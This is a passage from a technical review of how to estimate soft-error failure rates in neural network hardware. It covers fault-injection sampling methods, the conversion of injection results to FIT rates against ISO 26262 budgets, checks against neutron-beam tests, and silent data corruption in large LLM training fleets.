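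3. If the margin is still too wide, use the observed rate as p, choose a narrower margin and inject the number of faults that the formula gives.
4. Add the new results to the old ones and return to step 2.

An earlier iterative method halved the error margin in each round. The new method goes almost directly to the target margin when the observed rate is near 0% or 100%, and cuts the margin to a third when the rate is near 50%. It needs fewer rounds, so researchers stop the campaign to analyse results less often.

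In one run on ResNet-20, the first 670 faults gave a failure rate of 1.32% with a margin of 1.14 points. Another 206 faults brought the estimate to 1.28% with a margin of 0.98 points, which met the 1-point target. The true rate was 1.16%. The run used 876 injections instead of 16,625, but its result is compatible with any rate from 0.3% to about 2.3%. The method is more useful at a margin of 0.1 points, where it needed about 70,000 injections on average instead of 1.5 million.

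The method saves fewer injections as the target margin gets smaller. For a margin of 0.01 points, it injected about 5.3 million of ResNet-20's 17 million faults. For the layers of MobileNetV2 at a 1% margin, the paper reports a saving of 99.7%, but that is relative to the 14.9 million injections needed for every bit position in every layer. Relative to the 838,988 needed for the layers alone, the saving is 95%.

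The stopping rule can end a campaign too early when failures are rare. It calculates the margin of error from the observed failure rate, so a first sample with no failures gives a margin of zero and the campaign stops. With a target margin of 0.1 percentage points, the first sample has about 1,850 faults. If none of them causes a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.16%, which is outside the target. Calculating the margin from the binomial distribution avoids this because it gives an upper limit above zero even when the sample has no failures.

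### TreeFI

TreeFI, which Bires and colleagues based on the link between a flip's effect and the stored value, handles one layer and one bit position at a time:

1. Run the network without faults and record the layer's activations in a histogram. For weights, read the values directly.
2. Calculate how much flipping the bit would change each value, and divide the range of values into intervals in which the change is similar. A regression tree, a model that repeatedly splits a range where the outcome changes most, finds the boundaries. It produced at most about 15 intervals.
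3. Give each interval k a risk score rₖ between 0 and 1, which rises with the average size of the change.
4. Divide the injections between the intervals in proportion to Wₖ√(rₖ(1 − rₖ)), where Wₖ is the share of the layer's values that fall in the interval.
5. Inject the faults, measure the failure rate p̂ₖ in each interval and combine the results as W₁p̂₁ + W₂p̂₂ and so on.

The allocation rule gives more injections to intervals that contain more values and to intervals where the outcome is harder to predict. Suppose 90% of a layer's values lie in interval A, where a flip causes a failure 1% of the time, and 10% lie in interval B, where a flip causes a failure 40% of the time. The true failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%. If the risk scores equal these probabilities, the rule assigns 646 of 1,000 injections to A and 354 to B.

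Those injections would produce about 148 failures, a raw rate of 14.8%, which is three times too high because B is overrepresented. Weighting each interval by its share of the values corrects the estimate to 4.9%. A simple random sample would not need the weights, but it would need about 2.4 times as many injections for the same precision, because 90% of them would fall in A, where almost no injections cause a failure.

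ResNet8 is small enough that Bires and colleagues could inject every possible bit flip and check the estimates against the true rates. Each sampling method aimed for a 1% margin of error at 99% confidence.

| Method | Injections | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 9,437,184 | |
| Iterative | 979,021 | 9 h 35 min |
| Data-aware | 740,354 | 7 h 13 min |
| TreeFI | 34,934 | 28 min |

TreeFI had a smaller average error than the other two sampling methods, especially in the most vulnerable layers, and identified the same vulnerable bits as the exhaustive campaign. The iterative method needed more injections than the data-aware one, unlike in most of the 2025 comparisons. This is probably because the iterative method has to start with several hundred injections in every bit position of every layer, whereas the data-aware method makes very few in harmless positions.

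TreeFI still used twice as many injections as the 16,560 that the formula requires for a single network-wide estimate. It is worth using when engineers need to know which layers and bits are vulnerable.

The number of injections TreeFI needs also depends on a scaling factor in the risk scores, which the researcher chooses. Raising it from 1 to 10 cut the injections on ResNet8 from 100,046 to 34,934. If the scores are too low, the sample will be too small. Bires and colleagues tried 88 combinations of this factor and a second setting, and 60 stayed within one percentage point of the exhaustive results for every layer and bit, including all those with moderate values of the second setting. But this limit is lenient when most rates are close to zero, since an estimate of 0% would pass for a position with a true rate of 0.5%.

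TreeFI's largest savings were on vision transformers, for which there are no exhaustive injection results to compare against. On DeiT-Small, TreeFI needed 24,254 injections, and the data-aware method needed 72 times as many. On DeiT-Tiny, TreeFI covered every layer in 6 hours 42 minutes, while the data-aware method took 111.5 hours for three layers. Savings were smaller for weights, between 6-fold and 18-fold, because their values vary less. All these tests used single-bit flips in 32-bit floating-point numbers, and only beam tests and field records can show how closely such flips resemble real faults.

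### Samples that need weighting

The two methods estimated somewhat different failure rates for the three DeiT-Tiny layers they both covered. The estimates agreed once Bires and colleagues weighted the data-aware results by how often each interval occurs. It is a little surprising that weighting made a difference, because a uniformly random sample already contains each interval in roughly the right proportion. The data-aware campaign probably did not spread its injections evenly over the values, so more injections chosen the same way would not have corrected its estimate.

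The error can be much larger if a researcher pools samples from different bit positions without weighting them. In ResNet-20's largest layers, data-aware sampling assigns 13,577 of each layer's 16,563 injections (82%) to the top exponent bit, which is one bit in 32. Suppose faults in that bit cause failures 35% of the time and faults elsewhere never do. The layer's true failure rate is then 35%/32, or 1.1%, but about 29% of the injections would fail. A sample ten times larger would still give about 29%, with a narrower margin of error.

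### Searching for critical bits

Some researchers want to find the critical bits rather than estimate how common they are. *BinFI* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses the observation that most operations in a network are monotonic or nearly so, meaning that a larger input error produces a larger output error. If flipping one bit of a number is harmless, flipping a lower bit in the same direction should be harmless too. BinFI can therefore find the boundary between critical and harmless bits by binary search, handling the bits that hold 0 and those that hold 1 separately.

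Suppose a number has 16 bits that hold 0, and flipping any of the top three causes a failure. BinFI flips the eighth bit from the top and then the fourth, and neither causes a failure. It then flips the second and the third, and both cause failures. This locates the boundary between harmful and harmless bits in four injections instead of 16.

Across its benchmarks, BinFI found 99.56% of the critical bits with about a fifth as many injections as an exhaustive campaign. Random injection found about 19% with the same number of trials as BinFI. With as many trials as there were bits, it found about 63%, because it drew some bits repeatedly and missed others. BinFI's search is less reliable for networks with operations that are not monotonic. On a version of the AlexNet image classifier with one such operation, about a quarter of the bits that BinFI labelled critical were harmless.

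The share of BinFI's injections that cause a failure does not estimate the failure rate, because a binary search concentrates its tests near the boundary between critical and non-critical bits. In the example, two of the four tests (50%) caused a failure, but only three of the 16 bits (19%) are critical. BinFI can still estimate the rate by counting all the bits above the boundary, and its results were within about 0.2 percentage points of those from exhaustive injection. But Chen and colleagues recommend random injection for this purpose. On VGG11, random injection came within 0.2 points with a quarter as many trials.

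Importance sampling, which deliberately draws some faults more often than others, can be misread in the same way. *ISimDL* (Colucci, Steininger and Shafique, 2023) chose faults using the network's gradients, which measure how strongly each value affects the output. Up to 60% of the first hundred or so faults were critical, a share up to 15 times higher than with random sampling. The 60% measures how well the selection works, not the share of critical faults in the whole network. To estimate a failure rate, a researcher would have to give every fault some chance of selection and divide each result by the probability of drawing that fault.

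The difference between searching for failures and estimating their probability is especially large when failures are rare. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) tested self-driving software from Nvidia and Baidu. Its guided search found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours, while random injection over several weeks found none. The 561 faults are useful for deciding what to protect, but they do not show how likely such a fault is. The random campaign is better evidence of that, because finding no such faults puts an upper limit on their probability.

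### Choosing the inputs

The formula covers the choice of faults but not the choice of inputs. In the 2026 tests by Ahmadilivani and colleagues, changing the inputs changed the failure rate up to tenfold. Testing a single set of images would not have revealed this, however many faults they injected.

BinFI's benchmarks used ten inputs for each network, all of which the network handled correctly without faults. Suppose the failure rate varies between images with a standard deviation as large as its average. With ten images, the standard error is then about 32% of the average, even if the researcher injects every possible fault into each image. With 1,000 images, it is about 3%. The VGG16 tests covered only the first 100 values of each operation tested, because injecting into every value would have taken too long, so the measured rate of 9.1% may not hold for the whole network. That rate also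 reflects the number format, the same fixed-point format that Li and colleagues had found especially vulnerable.

For activation faults, a researcher can draw a new random image with each fault, so that the margin of error covers the whole test set. The population then consists of pairs of faults and images, which makes N much larger but adds almost nothing to the sample size. However, a test set of daytime photographs still gives no information about how the network handles faults in images taken at night.

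## Turning injection results into a failure rate

An injection campaign creates every fault it studies, so the vulnerability factor it measures is the probability that a fault, once present, causes a failure. Because this doesn't include how often faults occur, an engineer has to multiply it by the raw fault rate per bit and the number of bits that a fault can hit to get failures per hour.

### Deriving the rate

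Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk (2015), in *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors*, start from the law of total probability. They split the chance that one run of a program fails into separate terms for no fault, one fault, two faults and so on. Each term is the chance of that number of faults multiplied by the chance that they cause a failure. The term for no fault is zero, because without a fault there is no failure to count. The terms for two or more faults are negligible in a short run. Three field studies of DRAM found soft-error rates of 0.044 to 0.066 FIT per megabit. At the average of 0.057, a program that runs for one second and uses a megabyte of memory has a chance of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ of one flip and 8.8 × 10⁻²⁷ of two. This leaves

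P(failure) ≈ P(failure | 1 fault) × P(1 fault)

The probability that a run fails is approximately the probability of a failure given one fault, multiplied by the expected number of faults during the run. An injection campaign with one flip per run measures the first factor. The second is the raw fault rate per bit multiplied by the number of bits and the running time. The approximation assumes short runs and independent flips, so it fits activations better than weights that stay in unprotected memory for months and can collect several flips.

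A chip has several kinds of storage with different raw rates and vulnerability factors. Rates of rare events add up, so the failure rate of the whole chip is

failure rate = R₁N₁V₁ + R₂N₂V₂ + … + RₖNₖVₖ

where, for each component, R is the raw fault rate per bit in FIT, N is the number of bits and V is the vulnerability factor. Engineers can calculate one sum for critical SDCs and another for DUEs, using the corresponding vulnerability factors.

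N and V must describe the same set of bits. If a simulator injects faults only into registers that are in use, V applies only to those registers, so Yang and colleagues scaled their results down. Multiplying a software result by a chip's flip-flop count is even riskier, because it assumes that every flip-flop fault flips one bit in a weight or activation.

Shortcuts in the campaign can also distort V. One common shortcut is to test a single flip for each period between writing a value and reading it, since a flip at any moment in that period has the same effect. This distorts V unless each result is weighted by the number of faults it represents. Suppose a program uses nine bits for 12 clock cycles, which gives 108 possible faults. Of these, 52 are known to be harmless because the program never reads the flipped value. The other 56 fall into eight groups of seven equivalent faults, so eight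 tests are enough. If four tests fail, V is 4 × 7/108, or 26%, although 50% of the tests failed. In one real program, Schirmeier and colleagues found that leaving out the weights raised the apparent failure share from 13% to 46%.

### Raw rates and error-correcting memory

Raw rates come from test chips in particle beams, from the error logs of large computer installations, or from extrapolation. For their 2017 accelerator study, Li and colleagues corrected a mistake in a published measurement for 28-nanometre memory and projected the result to 16 nanometres, which gave 20.49 FIT per megabit.

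This step can introduce a larger error than the injection campaign. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues quote an SRAM figure of 0.0048 FIT per bit, or about 4,800 FIT per megabit, which is more than 230 times the lower rate. For the network with ten million 32-bit weights in unprotected memory, the higher rate gives one flip every 27 days and the lower one about one every 17 years. Different chip generations may explain part of the gap, but an engineer who takes a rate from the literature without checking which process it applies to could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

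The usual code in error-correcting memory repairs one flipped bit in each stored word and detects two. Single flips therefore add nothing to the sum, most double flips become DUEs, and only rarer patterns can still corrupt data silently. R for that memory becomes the rate of errors that the code misses, and the unprotected latches and flip-flops may then account for most of the sum.

Designers do not protect every memory this way because shorter words need proportionally more check bits. Such a code adds eight check bits to a 64-bit word, which increases storage by 12.5%, but six to a 16-bit word, which increases it by 37.5%. The small buffers next to each processing element deliver data in short words, so Li and colleagues looked for ways to protect them with less overhead.

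### An illustrative example

Suppose a chip has one million flip-flops with a raw fault rate of 10⁻⁴ FIT each, and an injection campaign finds that 2% of flip-flop faults change the network's decision. These numbers are invented. The chip's memories have error correction, and their contribution to the failure rate is small enough to ignore.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw fault rate of the chip | 1,000,000 × 10⁻⁴ FIT | 100 FIT |
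| Critical failure rate | 100 FIT × 2% | 2 FIT |
| Operating hours of 10,000 chips in a year | 10,000 × 8,760 | 87.6 million |
| Faults in the fleet per year | 100 × 0.0876 | 8.8 |
| Critical failures in the fleet per year | 2 × 0.0876 | 0.18 |

The fleet would have one critical failure about every six years. Without error correction, a 50-megabit buffer with a raw rate of 20 FIT per megabit and a vulnerability factor of 1% would add another 10 FIT, five times as much as the flip-flops contribute.

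The sampling margin carries over to the failure rate. If the campaign measured 2% with a margin of one percentage point, the true share could be from 1% to 3%, so the failure rate could be from 1 to 3 FIT, or 0.09 to 0.26 failures a year. About 750 injections give this margin at 95% confidence. About 19,000 would narrow it to 0.2 points and the failure rate to between 1.8 and 2.2 FIT.

More injections do not reduce the uncertainty in the raw rate, however. If the true raw rate could be between half and twice the assumed one, the failure rate could be anywhere from 1 to 4 FIT, even with a perfectly measured vulnerability factor.

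The example also assumes that the chips run continuously. FIT rates are based on hours of operation, so 10,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day would have about 0.007 such failures a year.

### Why percentages mislead

Suppose engineers add protective circuits to the chip. The new design has 1.5 million flip-flops, and only 1.5% of faults in a second campaign are critical.

| Design | Flip-flops | Raw fault rate | Critical share | Critical failure rate |
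|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000,000 | 100 FIT | 2% | 2 FIT |
| Protected | 1,500,000 | 150 FIT | 1.5% | 2.25 FIT |

The critical share fell by a quarter, but the chip fails 12.5% more often because the extra flip-flops are also exposed to faults. The protection would lower the failure rate only if it brought the share below 1.33%. The gap of 0.25 FIT would exceed its margin of error at 95% confidence only after roughly 32,000 injections into each design.

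Schirmeier and colleagues showed how easily this happens in software. They injected every possible memory fault into a tiny program that writes the word "Hi". The program occupies 16 bits of memory for eight cycles, and 48 of the 128 possible faults caused a failure, so 62.5% were harmless. Then they added four instructions at the start that do nothing. The number of possible faults rose to 192, the same 48 caused failures, and the harmless share rose to 75%. Adding enough idle instructions could push that share arbitrarily close to 100%.

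The same thing happened with real protection, when the team added checksums and duplicate copies of important data to two test programs from an operating system.

| | BIN_SEM2, original | BIN_SEM2, protected | SYNC2, original | SYNC2, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running time (cycles) | 560 million | 560 million | 313,132 | 10,170,140 |
| Memory used (bytes) | 942 | 1,134 | 264 | 496 |
| Share of faults that cause a failure | 12.03% | 0.01% | 12.93% | 1.24% |
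| Number of possible faults that cause a failure | 5.08 × 10¹¹ | 3.15 × 10⁸ | 8.55 × 10⁷ | 5.02 × 10⁸ |

Both programs improved greatly in percentage terms, but in absolute numbers BIN_SEM2 improved about 1,600-fold while SYNC2 became almost six times worse. SYNC2's protected version runs 32 times longer and uses nearly twice the memory, so it has 61 times as many possible faults, while its failure share fell only tenfold. Schirmeier and colleagues recommend multiplying each version's failure share by its number of possible faults before comparing them.

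This method counts failures per run, while FIT counts failures per hour, and the two rank the SYNC2 versions differently. If both versions ran nonstop for an hour, the protected one would fail about 5.5 times less often, because 1.24% of 496 bytes is much less than 12.93% of 264 bytes. But it would complete only 1/32 as many runs, so it would fail more often per run. For a camera network that must process 30 images a second, failures per image is the fairer measure, since a slower version is exposed to faults for longer on each image.

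This problem matters less when the difference is large. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), an accelerator for satellites, has a redundant mode that cut the share of injected faults that caused failures by about 96%, to between 0.20% and 0.25%, with 100,000 injections per scenario. Even if the protected design had twice as many places where faults could occur, its failure rate would still be about 92% lower.

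Comparisons between injection levels can have the same problem. A 2013 study of processors found that results from injecting faults into main memory and registers could be off by a factor of up to 45 compared with a simulation of individual flip-flops. Schirmeier and colleagues suspected that part of this discrepancy came from comparing percentages based on two very different sets of possible faults.

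### The failure budget in ISO 26262

Whether 2 FIT is acceptable depends on the use. For cars, the main reference is ISO 26262, the international standard on the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It assigns each safety goal, such as "the car must not brake without cause", an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, the strictest.

ISO (2018) covers hardware in Part 5 of the standard, which combines two metrics for the architecture with an assessment of the remaining risk. Texas Instruments (2020) lists the targets:

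| Level | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric | Random hardware failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | at least 90% | at least 60% | at most 100 FIT |
| ASIL C | at least 97% | at least 80% | at most 100 FIT |
| ASIL D | at least 99% | at least 90% | at most 10 FIT |

The single-point fault metric is the share of the hardware's total fault rate from faults that cannot violate the safety goal directly, because they are harmless or a safety mechanism handles them. The latent-fault metric concerns faults that go unnoticed until a second one occurs, such as a defect in a circuit that checks another circuit. The last column is the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF), the absolute rate at which such failures violate the goal. An engineer may analyze each cause of a violation instead of calculating the PMHF. For ASIL B, the standard only recommends these targets.

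The first two metrics are percentages, so they can mislead in the same way. If masked faults count as harmless, the original chip in the example has a single-point fault metric of 98% and the protected chip has 98.5%, although the protected chip fails more often. Both miss the 99% target for ASIL D but stay well below 10 FIT. Requiring an absolute limit as well as a percentage makes it harder to meet the standard by adding harmless hardware. According to *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019), the standard also requires metrics precise enough to distinguish between architectures, and a margin of 1 to 3 FIT might be too imprecise for that.

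The 10 FIT limit, or 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, applies to everything that contributes to the safety goal, including sensors, power supply and wiring. ISO allows companies that develop a system jointly to divide this budget between them. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the example of a 3 FIT control unit, which leaves 7 FIT for the other hardware. Within a chip, engineers often divide the budget by area, as Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024) did in *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*.

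A critical SDC rate differs somewhat from the quantity that the standard limits. One misclassified image may do no harm if the car's software combines many images. Crashes can violate a safety goal, but SDC figures leave them out. The standard's budget also covers permanent faults, which a soft-error calculation leaves out. A protection counts only if it reacts before the fault becomes dangerous. The budget excludes mistakes that the network makes without any fault, because the standard does not address how well a system performs when its hardware works.

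The 2018 edition is still in force. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a 12-week ballot on a draft of the next edition of Part 5.

### Failure rates of an accelerator, part by part

In 2017, Li and colleagues made an early attempt to compare a neural network accelerator's failure rate with this budget. They did not have the register-transfer-level design of any accelerator, so they modified an ordinary network simulator and matched each line of its code to a piece of hardware. They injected 3,000 faults into each component, one per run, and counted a failure when the predicted class changed.

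For the memories, they modelled Eyeriss, an accelerator with published specifications, and scaled it from 65 to 16 nanometres. The calculation for its main on-chip buffer shows the formula at work. The buffer holds 784 kilobytes, or 6.125 megabits. With ConvNet, a small network that sorts images into ten classes, 69.7% of the faults in the buffer changed the decision, so the rate is

20.49 FIT per megabit × 6.125 megabits × 0.697 = 87.5 FIT

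The table gives the rates in FIT for 16-bit fixed-point numbers. The other three networks sort images into 1,000 classes.

| Network | Main buffer | Weight buffers | Activation registers | Partial-sum registers | Arithmetic latches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 87.47 | 62.74 | 3.57 | 2.82 | 0.84 | 157.4 |
| AlexNet | 0.20 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 3.2 |
| CaffeNet | 0.09 | 2.71 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.007 | 2.8 |
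| NiN | 0.04 | 3.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.004 | 3.9 |

The memories contribute far more to the failure rate than the arithmetic does. They hold more bits, and the accelerator reads each stored value many times to save energy, so one flip can corrupt many results. In NiN, the weight buffers have a failure rate almost 1,000 times that of the arithmetic latches.

Li and colleagues concluded that an unprotected accelerator can exceed the automotive limit of 10 FIT by orders of magnitude. In this table only ConvNet exceeds it, by a factor of about 16, and a five-layer network that recognizes ten classes is unlikely to be used for driving a car. The other three would use about a third of the budget for the whole safety function, which is still too much for one part of one chip.

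An inconsistency in the paper also affects the result. The listed sizes of the three memories inside the processing elements are about eight times too large for the published rates, apparently because the list scales up both the number of elements and the memory in each. With the listed sizes, the weight buffers alone would have 22 to 31 FIT in the three larger networks, well over the limit. The published rates are probably more accurate, since an eightfold increase in total memory fits a chip of constant area.

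Some of the small entries are very uncertain. The rate of 0.04 FIT for NiN's main buffer corresponds to a vulnerability factor of 0.03%, or one failure in 3,000 injections. That count is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.23 FIT.

The number format affects both N and V. Switching NiN from 32-bit to 16-bit floating point cut the vulnerability factor of the arithmetic latches about sixfold. Their failure rate fell about twelvefold, from 0.10 to 0.008 FIT, because there were also half as many bits to hit.

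A layer's position also mattered. In AlexNet and CaffeNet, faults in the first two layers rarely changed the decision, because those layers end with a normalisation step that scales each value by its neighbours, which shrinks very large wrong values. NiN has no such step, and its layers were about equally vulnerable. Faults in the fully connected layers at the end of the other networks did more harm, because they spread at once to every value and few layers remain to mask them.

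These patterns suggested two low-overhead protections. The first is a range check, in which the engineer records the smallest and largest values in each layer during fault-free runs, adds a 10% margin, and treats anything outside as an error. The check caught 92.5% of the faults that would have changed a decision, and cut the estimated rate for Eyeriss from 8.55 to 0.35 FIT with 32-bit floating point. It worked less well with 16 bits (2.63 to 0.79 FIT), and the team did not expect it to help much with formats whose range is already narrow, because wrong values in those formats look like normal ones. The second protection replaces only the latches that hold the most sensitive bits with more fault-resistant ones. In AlexNet, this reduced the latches' failure rate 100-fold and increased latch area by 20% to 25%.

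All these rates leave out the control logic, the logic gates between latches, the main memory and the processor that directs the accelerator, so they cover only part of the chip's failure rate, even if the raw rate is right.

Looking back in 2025, Li and colleagues wrote that many people had previously assumed neural networks were largely immune to soft errors. Several injectors, including PyTorchFI, TensorFI and BinFI, followed the 2017 study. The range check led to Ranger, which limits values and made eight networks 3 to 50 times more resilient in tests without reducing their accuracy. The hardened latches also influenced commercial chips, but the details are confidential.

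## Checking estimates against particle beams and field records

Researchers can check injection results against particle beam tests and large operators' records, both of which involve faults that no researcher selected. Beams increase the rate of the transient faults that radiation causes. Operators' records can include any kind of fault, and most of the silent errors that operators have traced came from defective chips.

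### How a beam test measures a failure rate

A neutron beam gives a chip in a few hours the radiation it would otherwise receive over many thousands of years. A typical test of a GPU works as follows:

1. The researchers place the GPU in the beam, which is narrow enough to hit the chip but not the memory beside it.
2. The GPU runs the network repeatedly on the same inputs, and a program compares each output with a stored fault-free one.
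3. A monitoring program restarts the network if it crashes or hangs, and a remote-controlled switch restarts the whole computer if necessary.
4. The researchers divide the number of errors by the fluence, which is the number of neutrons that crossed each square centimetre during the test.

Engineers call the result the cross-section. Multiplying it by the natural flux at sea level, about 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour, gives errors per hour, and a further factor of a billion gives FIT:

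failure rate in FIT = (errors / fluence) × 13 × 10⁹

*Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* reports tests at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in Britain and Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The flux was about 3.5 × 10⁶ neutrons per square centimetre per second, or 1.26 × 10¹⁰ per hour. This is about 970 million times the natural flux at sea level, so one hour in the beam equals about 110,000 years of natural exposure. The paper's introduction gives the acceleration as about 8 times, apparently a slip for the "8 orders of magnitude" in its methods section, which is itself about ten times too low. These errors do not affect the failure rates, which depend on the fluence and not on the acceleration factor.

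Two faults almost never strike the same run under natural conditions, so the team kept the error rate in the beam below one per 1,000 runs. NVIDIA researchers followed a similar rule for *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020), which draws on beam data, but their error bars were wide because they tested only one GPU.

A beam result can depend on very few errors. In the 2026 tests by Ahmadilivani and colleagues, two vision transformers ran on RTX A2000 workstation GPUs with error-correcting memory switched on. Each configuration received about 3.33 × 10¹⁰ neutrons per square centimetre, which takes about 2.6 hours. For the images that the networks were least confident about, the cross-section for critical SDCs averaged 8.23 × 10⁻¹⁰ square centimetres. That corresponds to about 27 errors per configuration, and the rate at sea level is

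8.23 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 13 × 10⁹ = 10.7 FIT

This chip alone would use up the 10 FIT that ISO 26262 allows for a whole safety goal at the strictest level. The rate was about 2.2 FIT with the images that the networks were most confident about.

Each observed error adds about 0.4 FIT in this experiment. With randomly chosen images, one of the networks had a rate of about 0.7 FIT, or fewer than two errors per test on average. The largest gap in the paper, a 22-fold difference between low-confidence and random images, therefore probably depends on a single error. A test with no errors would only have shown that the rate was below about 1.2 FIT. Testing more images takes beam time that researchers rarely have. At an hour per image, a standard set of 50,000 would take 5.7 years.

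### Error-correcting memory and the shape of errors

*Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* compares beam results with several kinds of injected fault. The team ran the object detectors YOLOv1 and Faster R-CNN and the classifier ResNet on an Nvidia Tesla K40 GPU, and the later detector YOLOv3, in 16-bit and 32-bit versions, on the newer Tesla V100. Each network spent at least 24 effective hours in the beam. To protect business-sensitive information, the paper reports relative rates rather than FIT values.

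The team tested the K40 with memory error correction on and off. They tested the V100 only with it on, because that GPU's main memory is too close to the processor for the beam to hit one without the other.

Error correction cut SDC rates on the K40 by 14% to 22%, but the critical share of SDCs rose from 8% to 61% for YOLOv1 and from 5% to 25% for Faster R-CNN. These figures imply that critical errors became about six times as frequent for YOLOv1 and four times as frequent for Faster R-CNN. Error correction has no obvious way of causing wrong detections, so the small number of critical errors in a beam test may explain much of this increase. The team concluded, more cautiously, that error correction does not reduce critical errors.

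Crashes and hangs were more frequent than silent data corruptions in every configuration. Error correction increased crashes and hangs by up to 30%, because it turns double bit flips into detected unrecoverable errors.

To find out why critical errors persisted, the team irradiated GPUs that were only multiplying matrices, an operation that accounts for 70% to 86% of the work in these networks. The researchers sorted the wrong results by shape:

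- **Single:** one wrong value in the output matrix.
- **Line:** several wrong values in one row or column.
- **Square:** four or more wrong values that form a rectangle.
- **Random:** wrong values scattered over the matrix.

In most cases, one neutron corrupted more than one value. Square errors may be the most harmful to a network, and the team attributes them to faults in the scheduling or execution of many threads at once. Error-correcting memory removes many single and line errors, which often start in registers or caches, but it does not protect the scheduler, so the share of square errors rose when error correction was on.

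### Which injected faults match the beam

The same team then tried to reproduce the critical errors by injection, using a modified version of NVBitFI. GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, and a fault in a shared unit such as the scheduler can affect a whole warp. The team compared four fault models, two of which imitate such faults:

- a single bit flip in the result of one instruction;
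- a random value in place of that result;
- random values in all the threads of a warp;
- zeros in all the threads of a warp.

The researchers injected 2,000 faults of each kind into each version of YOLOv3. The mixture of all four kinds caused 3.53 times as many critical SDCs as single-bit flips alone in the 16-bit version, and 8.66 times as many in the 32-bit version. Only the mixture matched the beam results. Single-bit flips alone caused far too few critical SDCs, while random values across a whole warp caused too many, almost twice as many as the mixture.

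Single-bit flips could not reproduce the shapes of the errors. In matrix multiplication, they always produced one wrong value, whereas most errors under the beam involved several. Injecting random values across a warp produced mainly square patterns of errors.

The experiment is strong evidence against relying on single flips, but weaker evidence that this mixture is realistic. The mixture apparently contained equal numbers of the four faults, and there is no reason to expect neutrons to cause them equally often. The team also ran the injections on video frames that had already led to critical errors in the beam, which probably raised the failure rate.

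The percentages may not be comparable either. The beam results for YOLOv3, 21% at 16 bits and 27% at 32 bits, are shares of the silent errors, because nobody knows how many faults the hardware masked during a beam test. The injection results appear to be shares of all injected faults, so a close match between the two could be partly a coincidence.

### Comparing predicted and measured rates

Fernandes dos Santos, Hari and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying GPU Reliability*, tested whether injection can help predict a complete failure rate. They ran 15 programs, including two versions of YOLO, on the same two generations of GPU for 1,224 hours in the beam. (They equate this with more than 13 million years of natural exposure, but the flux they give implies about 135 million.)

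To predict a program's error rate, the researchers first ran small test programs in the beam to measure the raw error rates of individual operations, such as addition and multiplication. They multiplied each rate by a vulnerability factor from fault injection and adjusted the result for how heavily the program used the hardware. They then added up the rates for all the operations, including the rate for memory when error correction was off.

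Most of the predicted SDC rates were within a factor of five of the measured ones, and 25 of the 38 predictions were too low. The neural networks were among the harder cases to predict. On the K40 without error correction, YOLOv2 had 12 times as many SDCs in the beam as predicted, and YOLOv3 had a seventh as many.

The paper's average differences make its predictions look more accurate than they were, because the team gave underestimates a positive sign and overestimates a negative one, and the two partly cancel out. One average is 0.5, although no single ratio on this scale can lie between −1 and 1.

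For crashes and hangs, the predictions were far too low:

| GPU | Error correction | Measured DUE rate divided by prediction (average) |
|---|---|---|
| K40 | Off | 120 |
| K40 | On | 629 |
| V100 | Off | 60 |
| V100 | On | 46,700 |

The injectors cannot reach the scheduler, the instruction cache or the circuits that coordinate the GPU with the rest of the computer. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues concluded that faults there probably cause most crashes. More injections would not have helped, because they would all have hit the same accessible parts.

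The test was also easier than what an engineer faces when raw rates have to come from the literature. The raw rates in this test came from beam tests of the same GPUs, so the comparison mainly checked the vulnerability factors and the model of how programs use the chip.

### The limits of beam tests

Researchers running a beam test see only the final output, not where the fault struck, so they must infer the cause from the shape of the errors or from a separate simulation. In the YOLOv3 experiments, the link between square errors and the scheduler came partly from earlier RTL simulations. A beam test can therefore show that a network fails too often without identifying which circuit to protect.

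Beam tests also don't measure failures from ageing and manufacturing defects. The neutrons briefly disturb a working chip, and testers attribute every wrong output to them. A transistor that will wear out after a year of heavy use behaves normally in the test. The beam doesn't raise the rate of errors caused by alpha particles from the chip's own materials either, so a complete soft-error rate has to include these errors separately.

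Finally, a beam test requires an existing chip. An older chip is a poor substitute because error rates depend heavily on the manufacturing process. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found that the K40's registers had about ten times the error rate of those in the newer generation. Designers who want a failure rate before production can use beam data for the basic memory cells, but they need to simulate or calculate the rest.

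### Silent corruption in large fleets

Training large language models has made silent data corruption (SDC) easier to observe, because thousands of chips work on the same calculation for weeks. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites two cases. In 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, Meta had six unplanned interruptions that it attributed to SDC. Google estimated that an SDC event occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models.

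The most detailed SDC rate comes from *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes AEGIS, a ByteDance system that checks calculations during training. AEGIS compares results that the software already calculates twice, and uses checksums to check a sample of matrix multiplications. Over 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 SDC incidents on 13 faulty GPUs.

| Report | Exposure | Incidents | Incidents per billion device-hours |
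|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, training Llama 3 | about 20.7 million GPU-hours | 6 | about 290 |
| ByteDance, using AEGIS | 35 million GPU-hours | 18 | about 510 |
| Google, training Gemini | not given | one every week or two | cannot be calculated |

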